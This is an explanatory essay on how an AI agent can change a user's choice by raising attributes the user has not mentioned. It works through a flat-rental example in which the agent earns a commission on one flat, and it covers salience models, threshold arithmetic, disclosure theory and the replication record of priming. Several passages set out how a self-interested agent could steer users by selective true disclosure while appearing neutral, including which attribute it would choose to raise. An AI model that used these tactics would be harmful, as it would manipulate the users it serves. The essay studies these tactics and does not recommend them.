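# How AI agents can shape a user's preferences by priming them with attributes the user has not raised

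## What happens when an agent brings up a new attribute

An AI agent is software that converses in ordinary language and carries out tasks for a user, such as helping them make a choice. The user names the attributes they care about, and the agent searches, compares and suggests. If the agent brings up an attribute the user has not mentioned, it can change what the user chooses. Good advisers often raise new attributes as part of their job, as when a surveyor asks a buyer about damp. Salespeople and political campaigners also do it, for their own ends. Psychologists study part of the effect as priming, a change in judgement or choice that comes from making a consideration easier to bring to mind, without any new information about the options.

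### Two flats and a remark

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flat to rent and names two concerns, the rent and the commute. Of the two flats the agent finds, flat A is cheaper and closer to work, so it fits the user's stated concerns better. But the company that runs the agent earns a commission if the user takes flat B. The agent presents both flats and truthfully mentions that flat A is near a polluting waste incinerator. The user, who had not raised pollution, now finds flat A less appealing and takes flat B.

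An attribute is a feature on which the options differ and which can count for or against them, such as rent, commute or distance from pollution. Distance from pollution is an unraised attribute until the agent mentions it. An attribute's weight is how much it counts in the user's overall ranking of the flats. Two renters can agree on every fact about A and B, and that cleaner air is better, but still choose differently because one gives air quality more weight.

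"Preference" is harder to define. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes several competing definitions. Economists often infer preferences from what people choose, while other researchers ask people directly. Psychologists separate a desire, which aims at a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. The comparison matters for the flats because the user can still like everything they liked about A and yet come to prefer B. The definition also affects how one describes the case. Someone who sees only the signed lease will conclude that the user preferred B all along, while someone who saw only the opening request would have expected the user to choose A.

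The agent's goal is whatever its design or instructions direct it to bring about. It might be to find the user the best flat or to get them to lease flat B, and the same sentence about the incinerator can serve either goal. A self-interested goal is easy to write down. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), one agent's instructions offer it 100 points if the user ends up preferring an option with a hidden incentive and nothing if the user prefers the option that suits them best. They also require the agent to appear neutral throughout. An operator who earns a commission would have a commercial reason to write similar instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) see such incentives growing as more people reach the web through language models.

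The property setting is also plausible. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model plays an estate agent, asks home buyers about the features they value and collects a rating for each one. The system then uses those ratings to choose which features of a home to emphasise in its marketing text. As designed, it tends to emphasise features the buyer has already called important. An operator who wanted to sell flat B would only need to replace that selection rule with one that picks whichever features make B look good.

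Other designers have had agents bring up new attributes to help the user. *ChoiceMates* (2023) is a group chat for people making a decision in an unfamiliar field. A language model plays several characters who have already made the decision and found their own criteria. Each character argues for only one option, so the user hears one-sided advice from each and picks up criteria they might never have listed.

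### Why the user had not mentioned pollution

Some users will never have thought about the attribute the agent brings up. A person moving to the city from a village may not know that people choose flats by their distance from an incinerator, and so may have no view on how much that distance should count. When the agent mentions it, this user has to decide for the first time how much it matters to them.

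Other users have forgotten an attribute they care about. For example, a user may have left their last flat because traffic fumes aggravated a child's asthma, then forgotten about air quality after a week of comparing rents. The agent's remark reminds them of a concern they already have, and they decided long ago how much it matters. Such lapses are common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people facing important decisions left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to them, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. A user's silence about an attribute is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) later identified two causes of these gaps: people don't consider a broad enough range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough within the range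 they do consider. A renter who never considers health has the first problem, while one who considers health but thinks only of damp and mould has the second. An agent that mentions air quality helps both.

A user may also have assumed, without noticing it, that any flat on the ordinary market has tolerable air. Franke and de Jager analyse a similar case in *The Relevance of Awareness*. Bob is deciding whether to bake Alice a birthday cake. Baking is worth 1 to him if she likes cake and 0.5 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0, so he plans to bake. Then Alice says that the eggs might be off. Bob had unconsciously assumed they were fresh, and a cake made with bad eggs is worth −5. Alice has added a possibility to his decision without saying how probable it is. Since Bob thinks it more likely than not that she likes cake, baking is still the better choice unless he puts the chance of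 bad eggs above about 13 to 17 per cent.

Bob can estimate that probability from what he knows about his eggs. Or he can reason, as Franke and de Jager suggest, that Alice would only have brought the eggs up if she thought it mattered, so she probably believes they are off. Similarly, a renter can infer that the incinerator must be a serious problem because the agent mentioned it. This inference is sensible if the agent wants the renter to end up in a good flat. But if the agent mentioned the incinerator because of a commission on flat B, the same inference misleads the renter, even though everything the agent said was true.

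Finally, the user may have considered pollution and judged it unimportant. Suppose they read about the incinerator last month, looked up its emissions and decided not to worry. They already have the attribute in mind and know the relevant fact, so the agent's remark ought to change nothing. Franke and de Jager give a harmless example of this too. Alice asks whether Bob's allergies will react to shortbread, and Bob thanks her for the reminder and carries on, since he is allergic only to nuts. Alice still had good reason to ask, because she couldn't tell whether he had thought of it.

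An honest agent is usually in Alice's position. It cannot tell why the user left out air quality, and it cannot ask without mentioning it. "Did you leave out air quality on purpose?" is a considerate question, but it makes the user think of air quality as surely as a statement would. Franke and de Jager note that just mentioning a possibility should make the hearer aware of it.

### Awareness, information and weight

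The remark about flat A can affect the user in three ways at once. It can bring pollution to mind as something that could matter, inform them that flat A is close to a source of it, and lead them to give pollution more weight because the agent has just drawn attention to it. Only the last effect is priming in the narrow sense.

Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge make similar distinctions in *Salient Preference Dynamics*. They start with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's earlier view that a preference can change because the person's beliefs change or because their values do. They add a third cause, a change in salience, meaning how much attention each attribute gets relative to the others. One of their examples is an estate agent who has a private interest in which home a buyer picks and points out different features of different homes. In their model, how good the buyer finds a given price or garden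 stays fixed. Only the weights on price and garden change, but that can be enough to reverse the buyer's ranking of the homes. They treat unawareness, the failure to consider something at all, separately.

Political scientists who study elections have long distinguished the weight voters give an issue from the information they have about it. They use the term issue priming for campaigns or news that change which issues people judge candidates by. *Voter Priming Campaigns* (Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, 2024) cites research in which campaigns often change how important issues seem to voters without changing their views of the candidates or issues. The paper contrasts this with persuasion, where a campaign improves what voters think of a candidate's policy on an issue. In its model, the saliences of all the issues add up to 1, so when one issue becomes more salient, the others together lose the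 same amount. If flat-hunting works the same way, a remark about pollution also makes the rent count for less, even if nobody mentions the rent.

Awareness and weight are harder to separate from each other than either is from information. An attribute the user isn't aware of plays no part in the choice, so any first mention raises its weight from zero. It would be odd to call that whole increase priming, because some of it is the user applying their own values to something they had missed. A reasonable benchmark is the weight the user would give the attribute after unhurried thought about all the attributes. Awareness should account for any increase up to that level, and anything beyond it comes from the mention itself. Nobody can observe this benchmark directly, which is one reason people can disagree in good faith about whether a particular remark helped.

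Changing the wording of the remark gets some way towards pulling the effects apart:

| What the agent does | Awareness | Information about the flats | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists both flats' distances from the incinerator next to rent and commute, without comment | Yes | Yes, for both flats | Probably a small rise |
| Says, before showing any flats, that some renters think about pollution | Yes | None | May rise |
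| Remarks that flat A is close to a source of pollution | Yes | Yes, for flat A only | May rise |
| Repeats a distance that the user has already read and taken into account | No change | None | The only thing left to change |

An agent that states the distances without emphasis comes close to only giving information. But the figures still make the user think of pollution, and they may draw attention on their own. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) summarises salience theory in economics, which holds that consumers give too much weight to attributes that stand out relative to the average of the options in front of them. If A is 300 metres from the incinerator and B is nine kilometres away, the distance will stand out even in a plain table.

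If the agent mentions pollution without giving any distances, the remark no longer conveys any facts about the flats. Franke and de Jager's later chapter *Now That You Mention It* explains that such a remark can still matter to a decision by making the hearer aware of a possibility. But if the agent brings up pollution in general terms just as the user is looking at flat A, the user may well infer that A has a problem, so the remark would convey information after all. In the table, the agent therefore speaks before it has shown any flats.

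The repeated distance is the clearest case, because the user already knew about the incinerator and how far away it was. If hearing the figure again moves them towards flat B, and they haven't taken the repetition as a hint that the danger is worse than they thought, then they moved because they gave the distance more weight.

A user can check a distance on a map and correct the agent if it was wrong, but they have no comparable way to check how much the distance should count. Whether an agent that exploits this is manipulating the user is a separate moral question, and showing that the user now gives distance more weight doesn't answer it.

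### When there was no earlier preference

So far the example has assumed that the user had ranked the flats before the agent spoke, but often they may not have. Many psychologists and economists hold that people form many of their preferences while choosing, from whatever information and comparisons are at hand, instead of retrieving a ranking they already had. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the evidence for this process, called preference construction, and conclude that even asking people what they prefer intervenes in how the preference forms. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and hold steadier ones as they gain experience. Their example is an expectant father shopping for his first pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and some light, but he doesn't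 know which is better, since a heavy one might be more stable and a light one easier to steer, or how much the difference should count. A mother who has already owned a heavy one is sure that she wants a light one and that this matters more than anything else. Renters probably vary in the same way. Someone on their fifth lease may have a settled ranking of A over B, which the agent's remark then disturbs. A first-time renter knows that clean air is better than dirty air but has never had to give up a short commute to get it, and may have had no ranking when the agent mentioned the incinerator. In that case it is misleading to say that the agent changed the user's preference. One can still ask which flat this user would have come to prefer if the agent had said nothing, or had mentioned street noise instead.

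## How one added attribute can reverse a choice

Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard way for decision analysts to describe a choice like the one between the two flats. They treat each option as a list of attributes, give each attribute a value, and combine the values into one score. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes this as the usual way to account for the reasons behind a preference. The simplest version adds the values, which is enough to calculate how much weight a new attribute needs before it reverses a choice.

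### The arithmetic of the two flats

In the additive model, an option's score is the sum of weight times value across all its attributes, and the weights sum to 1:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose a user rates two flats from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Flat A gets 80 for rent and 70 for commute, and flat B gets 60 for each. With equal weights, A scores 75 and B scores 60. A wins under any weights on these two attributes because it is better on both. Its lead ranges from 10 points if the user cares only about the commute to 20 points if they care only about the rent. An agent that earns a commission on flat B therefore cannot change the choice by getting the user to reweigh rent and commute, and needs to bring up an attribute the user has not raised.

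On distance from pollution, flat A rates 20 and flat B rates 90. Let this new attribute take a weight of s, and let the old weights shrink in proportion, so that each is multiplied by (1 − s). The scores become:

A: 75(1 − s) + 20s = 75 − 55s

B: 60(1 − s) + 90s = 60 + 30s

Flat B overtakes flat A once 85s exceeds 15, which happens when s is above 15/85, or about 0.18.

| Weight on distance from pollution | Score of flat A | Score of flat B |
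|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 69.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 66 |
| One third | 56.7 | 70 |

A user who weights all three attributes equally is in the bottom row, where B wins easily. To reverse the choice, the agent only has to get the user to give pollution a little over half that equal weight.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Call A's lead on the old attributes m and B's lead on the new attribute d. A's overall lead is then m(1 − s) − ds, which reaches zero when

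s = m / (m + d)

Here m is 15 and d is 70. If A had led by only 3 points, a weight of about 0.04 on pollution would have been enough to reverse the choice. If A had led by 60, the weight would have had to be about 0.46. Users who are nearly undecided are therefore the easiest to move. Which of the old attributes loses weight makes little difference. The threshold is about 0.17 if all the new weight comes from rent and about 0.19 if it all comes from the commute.

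Whether the reversal is good for the user depends on the weight they would give pollution after careful thought. Suppose that weight is 0.1, but the agent's remark leads them to use 0.2 instead. They take flat B, which is 6.5 points worse than A at a weight of 0.1. Now suppose the weight they would settle on is 0.3, but the agent doesn't mention pollution. They take flat A, which is 10.5 points worse than B at that weight. An agent with a rule against raising new attributes would avoid causing the first loss but fail to prevent the second.

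### Why the values can stay fixed

Hyland and colleagues set out the conditions under which the additive formula describes a person exactly. They suppose that the person has one ranking of the options for each way of dividing attention among the options' features. They call each division a salience distribution, which is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Three of the six axioms are standard in economics. Under any one division of attention, the person can compare any two options. If they rank x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, they rank x at least as high as z. Their rankings are also continuous, so a small enough change to an option cannot move it above another that it was clearly below.

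The remaining axioms are about attention. Someone who attends to a single feature must be indifferent between options that match on it, so a renter who thinks only about rent doesn't mind which of two equally priced flats they get. For every feature, there must also be some change that would affect the person's ranking when they give that feature some attention. The most demanding axiom, affine salience dependence, requires one option's lead over another to change linearly as attention shifts steadily from one division among the features to another. Flat A leads by 15 points when the user gives pollution no thought and trails by 70 when they think of nothing else, so it must trail by 27.5 halfway between. The lead reaches zero at the threshold of 0.18.

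Hyland and colleagues' theorem is that a person satisfies all six axioms exactly when each feature j has a fixed value function vⱼ such that, for every salience distribution s,

the person ranks x at least as high as y if and only if Σ sⱼvⱼ(xⱼ) ≥ Σ sⱼvⱼ(yⱼ)

A ranking can reverse without any change in the values because only the weights depend on s. The flats have three features, the minimum the theorem assumes. Before the remark, the user's attention is divided among them as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and afterwards it might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The pollution ratings of 20 and 90 stay the same, but they didn't affect the ranking before the remark because their weight was zero.

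This fits a renter who has forgotten about air quality better than one who has never considered it, since the second renter may have no rating for it yet. In Hyland and colleagues' example, a student choosing between computer science and medicine already knows the expected salary and difficulty of each. Computer science is worth 50 to the student for salary and 20 for difficulty, while medicine is worth 80 and 10. With equal attention to each feature, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If difficulty gets 80% of the student's attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24. Difficulty must get more than 75% of the attention to reverse the choice, so a passing remark would probably not be enough.

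Shifts in attention can also help people act on aims they already have. Hyland and colleagues cite research in which real-time feedback on resource use cut energy consumption by 22 per cent for the behaviours it targeted. Their theorem assumes the straight-line axiom, though, which real people may not satisfy. Someone might be unconcerned about pollution when paying it little attention, for example, then panic as their attention increases.

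### Reasons that switch on and off

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) explains similar reversals without numerical weights. In this account, a property of the options either motivates a person at a given moment or doesn't, and the properties that do make up the person's motivational state. The person also has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation. Of two options, the person prefers the one whose combination of motivating properties ranks higher.

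One example is a choice between cakes. A person ranks the combination of sweet and healthy highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When only sweetness motivates them, they prefer a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. Once health motivates them too, they prefer the healthy one. Their ranking of the combinations, called the weighing relation, stays the same throughout.

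Flat A is cheap and close to work, and flat B has clean air. Before the agent mentions pollution, the user is comparing "cheap and close to work" with nothing, and afterwards they are comparing it with "clean air". If they still prefer the first combination, repeating the remark has no effect. In Hyland and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra emphasis might still push the weight past the threshold.

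Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to explain what makes a property motivating, but mention attention, awareness, understanding and emotional response as candidates. If emotion matters, a vivid description of the incinerator could sway a user who was unmoved by its distance alone. They also allow for one motivating property to crowd out another. In their example, people who focus on the financial reward for an action may lose sight of the good it does for others. A later version of their theory, in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), also includes properties that an option has only in a particular context. Being the cheapest flat on the list would be one, and an agent that draws up the list controls which flat has it.

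If nobody can see the weights or the motivating properties, a theorist can explain any choice after the fact. For example, if the user took flat B, the theorist can say that s must have been above 0.18. Dietrich and List reply that their theory becomes testable once researchers commit in advance to a claim about what motivates people and when. If at most three properties can motivate someone at once, for instance, that person can sort options into no more than eight ranks, because three yes-or-no properties allow only eight combinations. In the flat example, a researcher could measure the user's weights before and after the remark and check whether the choice follows from them.

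### Choosing which attribute to raise

The agent can usually choose from several attributes the user has not raised, such as street noise, damp, daylight or the quality of local schools. Shaki and colleagues' model of election campaigns suggests how a self-interested agent would choose among them.

Each candidate in the model has a budget to spend on publicising issues. Each unit of money spent on an issue raises its salience by a fixed amount, which is larger for issues that voters take up more readily. Shaki and colleagues then divide each issue's salience by the total, so that the saliences again sum to 1. To get a voter's probability of supporting a candidate, they multiply the candidate's quality score on each issue by that issue's salience and add the results.

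Shaki and colleagues prove that when parties compete for vote shares, a party that knows how the others are spending can always do at least as well by putting its whole budget into one issue as by spreading it. They also show that in a two-candidate race where only winning matters, each candidate should spend everything on the issue that adds most to their lead, whatever the rival does. How much an issue adds depends on how far ahead voters rate the candidate on it and how easily it gains salience.

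In the example of the two flats, Flat A starts 15 points ahead. Suppose each unit of emphasis the agent gives an attribute adds 1 to that attribute's salience before the division by total salience. A unit of emphasis on pollution then cuts A's lead by 70 points. If B is 30 points better on street noise, a unit on noise cuts the lead by 30. The division changes the size of the remaining lead but not which flat is ahead. The agent needs about 0.21 units to reverse the choice if it talks only about pollution and 0.5 if it talks only about noise. Dividing its effort equally takes 0.3 units, more than pollution alone, because half the effort goes to the weaker attribute. Noise would become the better attribute to emphasize if users were three times as easy to interest in it, since the agent would then need only about 0.17 units.

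Shaki and colleagues modelled competing candidates, so applying their result to a single agent is an inference. A lone agent has no opponent to answer its remark about the incinerator by pointing out something in flat A's favour. If the result applies to a lone agent, one well-chosen remark should serve it better than a long sales pitch. The remark would also be harder to spot, because a good adviser might make the same one.

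The inference may not hold in full. Shaki and colleagues note that real candidates spread their budgets over several issues, and suspect that their result differs because they assume salience grows linearly with spending. If a second mention of pollution moves the user less than the first did, the agent should turn to noise or damp. The result can also fail when there are more than two candidates and only winning counts. Shaki and colleagues give a case in which a candidate can share first place only by splitting the budget evenly between two issues. Similarly, if a third flat, C, is cheap and has clean air but stands on a noisy road, the agent might need to mention pollution to make the user prefer B to A, and noise to make them prefer B to C.

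Shaki and colleagues also describe earlier research on a single manipulator who decides which issues voters will care about. In one version, where each issue either counts fully or not at all, finding an effective manipulation is computationally hard in general, even with a single voter. This offers a renter little protection, because ten possible attributes give only 1,024 combinations, and a program can try them all.

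Whether an agent has a reason to be truthful about an added attribute depends on its incentives. Habibi (2023), in *Communicating Preferences to Improve Recommendations*, models a seller who earns the same profit on either of two phones and nothing if the buyer walks away. Only the buyer knows how much she values camera quality relative to battery life. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, she says which attribute matters more to her and he recommends the phone that is better on it, because a useful recommendation makes a sale more likely. A letting agent who earned the same fee on both flats would likewise have a reason to find out whether pollution matters to the user and to say truthfully which flat is less polluted, but the commission on flat B removes that reason.

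### What a careful listener can learn from silence

A user might hope to catch a self-interested agent by noticing what it leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the logic behind this hope in 1981. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) illustrates it with restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F and can choose whether to display them. Restaurants with an A will display it, so customers who see no grade can infer that the restaurant did not get an A. Restaurants with a B then have a reason to display theirs, since customers would otherwise assume that they might have anything from a B to an F. The same reasoning applies to those with a C, and so on down the scale, until only the restaurants with an F have nothing to gain by displaying their grade. Economists call this unravelling.

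A user who hears that flat A is near an incinerator can reason in the same way that flat B may be near one too, since the agent gave no distance for B. If B were well away from any source of pollution, the user might think, an agent trying to rent it out would surely have said so.

The argument depends on the speaker being unable to lie, the listener knowing that the speaker has the information, and the cost of disclosure being low enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full unravelling remains possible as long as disclosing never costs more than the value implied by the worst possible news. An agent can easily meet that condition, because adding a line of text takes almost no effort.

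The standard argument assumes that the listener responds to every small change in belief, for instance by buying slightly less, so it is harder to apply to a choice between two flats. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines listeners who must pick from a few options and so cannot adjust finely. A renter will take flat B if it seems even slightly better than flat A on balance. An agent may then be able to keep quiet about a moderately bad fact about B, because the suspicion its silence raises isn't strong enough to make the user switch back to A.

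People also do less of this reasoning than the theory requires. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann note in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* that many experiments have found incomplete unravelling, and that one proposed explanation is that senders don't think enough steps ahead. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders tended to disclose good results and withhold bad ones, and receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence. It also suggests that silence is easier to notice when the sender has several attributes to report, because the receiver is more likely to see some disclosed and others missing. For example, if an agent gives the rent, commute and floor area of both flats but the pollution figures for only one, the user can see that something is missing.

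### Silence about something the user has never considered

Only a user who knows that an attribute exists can notice that it is missing. Halpern and Piermont point out that a customer who has never heard of hygiene grades learns nothing when a restaurant has no grade posted in its window. A restaurant with a poor grade therefore has no reason to show it to that customer.

Even a restaurant with a decent grade may choose not to reveal it. In one of their examples, restaurants have a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and a meal is worth that number to the customer. Before hearing about any grades, the customer gives quality 1 a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, so the expected value of a meal is 1.75. If a restaurant of quality 2 reveals its grade and the customer understands that there are three grades, the expected value rises to 2. But the customer might think the grade comes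 from a cruder scale that lumps qualities 1 and 2 together. The expected value would then fall to about 1.33, and the restaurant would do better to say nothing. An honest agent has a similar problem. Telling a user that "Flat B has an energy rating of C" may put them off if they have never seen the scale, even if most flats have a worse rating.

In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use a stricter analysis of what cautious players would do to reach the general conclusion that all the speaker's information comes out when the listener is aware of everything relevant, but may not otherwise.

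Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this prediction in a laboratory. Participants played seller and buyer. The seller knew whether a good had quality 2 or 3 and could be vague about it but could not lie. The buyer then bought between one and four units at 4 dollars each. After 15 rounds, the experimenters added a second attribute, a feature that came in versions a and b. In some sessions they told both players about it, and in others they told only the seller.

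The worst good in the game has quality 2 and feature a. A buyer who knows this should buy one unit, for a payoff of 14. A buyer who knows only that the quality is 2 will buy two units, expecting a payoff of 16 but receiving 8. The second unit raises the seller's income from 4 dollars to 8. A seller who understands the game should therefore reveal the quality and not mention the feature, and a buyer unaware of the feature has no reason to find that suspicious.

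In the 2017 draft, Li and Schipper found less unravelling when buyers were unaware of the feature, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only marginally significant. In the 2025 version, they again report results consistent with the prediction but trace them to an unexpected cause. Some sellers naively told buyers about the feature, and the buyers became confused. These results are weak evidence for the theory, in which the harm comes from sellers who keep quiet. They also suggest that bringing up a new attribute can make people worse at choosing for a while, even when the speaker isn't trying to exploit them.

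Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, model when a supplier will make a buyer aware of a new possibility. The buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs. If the buyer has never imagined that some suppliers are very inefficient, an ordinary supplier may profit from mentioning them, because it looks better by comparison. This can fail when there are more than three types of supplier. If the buyer is unaware only of more efficient suppliers, no supplier of any type mentions them.

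The agent in the example has the same reason to mention the incinerator near flat A. Suppose that flat B lies on a flood plain and that the user has never thought about floods. The agent can leave floods out without being questioned, because the user won't know to ask about them. But if it mentions the pollution near flat A, the user can then ask about flat B's air.

### Steering people with true but partial information

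Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2011), in *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives*, built an agent that influences people by choosing what to tell them. It plays a traffic centre that knows how busy three roads are, one free and two with tolls of $4 and $8. The driver has to reach a meeting and loses money for every minute they are late. The centre earns more when drivers take a toll road that isn't congested. It may withhold some of what it knows, but everything it tells the driver must be true.

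The researchers recruited 308 people in the United States and told them what the centre wanted. They also used the centre's published rule for sending messages to calculate the probability of every traffic pattern given the message. They showed each driver these probabilities, so the drivers didn't have to do any of the suspicious reasoning themselves.

In a first game, the agent assumed that drivers would maximise their money. It earned an average of 2.15 dollars per driver, but would have earned only 0.56 if they had behaved that way. The drivers paid attention to tolls and traffic but almost ignored how long they had before the meeting. Azaria and colleagues then fitted an additive model to these choices, which scores each road by a weighted sum of travel time, toll and level of traffic. A driver's probability of taking a road is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a road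 with a slightly higher score is only somewhat more likely to be chosen. If renters choose this way, crossing the threshold of 0.18 makes flat B the more probable choice, but an agent could gain from added weight even below the threshold.

In a second game, the agent with the learned model earned 0.58 points per driver, while the agent that assumed rational drivers earned 0.28. After any of the learned-model agent's four messages, a driver who wanted the most money should have taken the free road. But after two of them, more than 60 per cent of drivers paid a toll.

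Azaria and colleagues conclude that the better agent's gains did not come at the drivers' expense. Drivers earned an average of $19.94 with it and $20.42 with the other agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But both agents worked for the centre, so the comparison does not show how much more the drivers would have earned with an agent that told them everything.

The experiment also differs from the incinerator case because the drivers already knew that tolls and traffic mattered, and the agent changed only what they believed about the traffic. It shows that an agent can profit by telling people only the true facts that favour its preferred option (selective disclosure), even when they know its motive. It does not test whether a new attribute would have influenced the drivers further.

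### Where adding up scores goes wrong

In the additive model, each attribute contributes to the score independently of the others, but in many real choices the value of one attribute depends on another. In Li and Schipper's game, feature a is useful when the good has quality 3 and useless when it has quality 2, so nobody can value the feature without knowing the quality. Similarly, a balcony may be worth a lot on a quiet street and very little beside an incinerator.

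Interactions like these also mean that an attribute can matter even when the options are equal on it. The threshold formula m/(m + d) excludes this possibility, because if B has no lead on the new attribute, d is 0 and the threshold is 1, so the attribute can never reverse the choice. Dietrich and List deliberately leave this restriction out of their theory, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are in mind. Suppose a renter is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby, and the agent mentions that both have fast broadband. The renter starts to think about working from home, so the commute matters less and the renter chooses the cheap flat.

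Some users will not trade one attribute for another. A parent whose child has asthma may refuse any flat within a kilometre of the incinerator, however low the rent. A single mention of the incinerator is then enough to rule out such a flat, and no weight below 1 on that attribute can represent the refusal at every possible rent.

The effect of a weight also depends on how people rate the options. The user gave the flats 20 and 90 for distance from pollution. If they had thought the difference was minor and given 50 and 60, B's lead would have been 10, and the threshold would have risen from 0.18 to 0.6. A figure of 0.18 therefore cannot be interpreted without the ratings, and researchers cannot compare the weights of two users who rate the same flats on different scales.

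A new attribute can also change beliefs about the old ones. Halpern and Piermont describe someone who sees another person act strangely and concludes that the person is irrational. When the observer becomes aware of something they had never considered, they realise they hadn't fully understood the situation and begin to think the other person may have had good reasons. Halpern and Piermont use this example to argue against reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which becoming aware of something new should never change the relative likelihood a person assigns to two familiar possibilities. A renter might have thought that flat A was cheap because its landlord was generous. After hearing about the incinerator, they may decide that the rent reflects problems with the flat and wonder what else is wrong with it. In the additive model, that renter would seem to weight pollution very heavily, when in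 fact they had become less confident about everything else.

The model gives the weight at which the user's choice reverses, but not how much weight a remark produces. If one mention of the incinerator raises s to 0.05, the user still prefers flat A by more than 10 points, but if it raises s to 0.2, they choose flat B. Finding out which is more likely requires measuring how real people respond.

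## What priming is and how well it is supported

Psychologists use the word "priming" for several effects in which a passing cue changes what people think or do, and some of these effects are much better supported than others. In behavioural priming, an incidental cue changes what people do without their noticing the link. The best-known claim is that students walk more slowly after a word puzzle about old age. In attribute priming, a cue makes one attribute of a product matter more in a choice, as when coins in the background of a web page lead shoppers to care more about price. In issue priming, news or campaigns change which issues people judge politicians by. An agent's remark about an incinerator isn't exactly like any of these, so it is unclear whether a failed replication counts against the claim that the remark would affect a user's preferences.

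### The steps from a cue to a choice

Most accounts of priming share the same steps. First, a cue makes a concept easier to recall, or more "accessible" in psychologists' terms. The evidence for this step is strong. People who have just read "nurse" recognise the word "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, call this semantic priming and distinguish it from the claim that such cues then change attitudes and behaviour. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, describes the priming effects of cognitive psychology, where each person responds many times, as highly replicable.

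The person then judges whether the concept applies to the question they are answering. Weingarten and Hutchinson, in *The Effect of Salience on Valuation*, give the example of a survey that asks how dishonest politicians are and then how dishonest the politician Bob Dole is. The first answer is still fresh, but the respondent has to decide whether it is relevant to Dole. If several pages separate the two questions, the first answer may not come to mind, and then its relevance makes no difference.

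A concept that is both accessible and relevant enters the judgement. Weingarten and Hutchinson write its weight as a product:

w(x) = a(x) × b(x)

Here a(x) is the accessibility of consideration x, from 0 to 1, and b(x) is how informative the person takes x to be. Suppose a renter would give air quality an importance of 10 if they had it fully in mind, but its accessibility is only 0.2, so it counts for 2. If the agent's remark raises its accessibility to 0.8, it counts for 8, although the renter's view of how much air quality matters hasn't changed. Weingarten and Hutchinson argue that this view may change too, because people can come to see a consideration as more relevant when it is easy to bring to mind. The remark would then raise both a(x) and b(x).

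Finally, people may correct for the influence if they notice it. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows, whose work on behavioural priming started much of the later dispute, say so in a passage reproduced in Penn State Psychology's *A replication failure*. They cite earlier research in which a prime had opposite effects on people who knew it might influence them and people who didn't. In their view, the effect depends on whether people realise the cue might influence them, not on whether they see it. A renter who suspects the agent of pushing air quality might discount it, perhaps by too much, and accept worse air than they would have after calm thought.

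### Behavioural priming and its failed replications

In a study by Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and some of them got words associated with old age. The researchers then secretly timed each student's walk down the corridor. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and both times the students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the differences as 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, so these results are remarkable for exposure to a few words.

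Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in Belgium with a larger sample, measured walking speed objectively instead of with a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected slow walking, and the stopwatch times matched the experimenters' expectations even more closely than the objective times. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this and one other attempt to replicate the 1996 study, and records both as failures.

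Bargh replied that neither his experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch had known which students had seen the old-age words. If so, expectations probably don't explain his original result, but this doesn't explain why Doyen and colleagues found no effect. He also argued that they had made the cue too strong. They had put an old-age word into all 30 sentences, so students might have noticed the theme, which could cancel an unconscious effect. Some students could name the theme when asked, though nearly all denied that it had affected their walking. Bargh's defence makes the effect depend on people missing the connection, whereas an agent that says "flat A is near an incinerator" states the connection openly.

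The blog Replication Index combined the 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Its analysis, which has not been peer reviewed, gives an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, a study of 30 people would have about a 20 per cent chance of finding a significant effect, and two such studies would have about a 4 per cent chance of both finding one. Bargh and his colleagues, who found one in both of their studies, were either lucky or had something unusual in their set-up. One suggestion is that the word "Florida" made New York students think of a relaxed southern way of life instead of old age.

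Reviews of the wider literature disagree about whether cues of this kind affect behaviour. Dai and colleagues (2023) pooled a much larger set of studies and concluded that the effect is real and remains after the best available corrections for bias. But Replication Index reports an average effect of only 0.02 in the preregistered studies among them, where researchers had committed to their methods in advance.

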